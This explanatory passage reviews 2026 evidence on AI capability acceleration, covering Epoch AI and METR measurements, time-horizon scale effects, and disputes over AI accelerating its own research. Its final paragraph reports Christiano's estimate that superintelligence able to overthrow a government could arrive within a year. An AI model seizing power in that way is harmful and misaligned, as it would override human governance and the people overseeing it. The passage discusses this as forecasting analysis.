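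Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), nostalgebraist notes that the rate of improvement on ECI roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic only in late 2025. An average of the two companies would show two smaller accelerations. A record of the best model at each date can mostly follow one company and then the other, so it does not necessarily smooth out the staggered changes.

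A jump in one of these measures can also come from the measure's scale. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks become little harder for AI as the human time rises from 2 to 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Even if a model improved steadily, its time horizon would appear to jump between 2 and 30 minutes.

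Companies also differ on whether AI is speeding up its own development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and the company's internal capability index rose at a steady rate. Patel recounts that METR concluded progress on well-scoped tasks at Anthropic was twice as fast as a year before, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

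Gradual progress might not leave much time to prepare. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If that happened, there would be little time for the four-year doubling of world output that he predicted in 2018 would come first.
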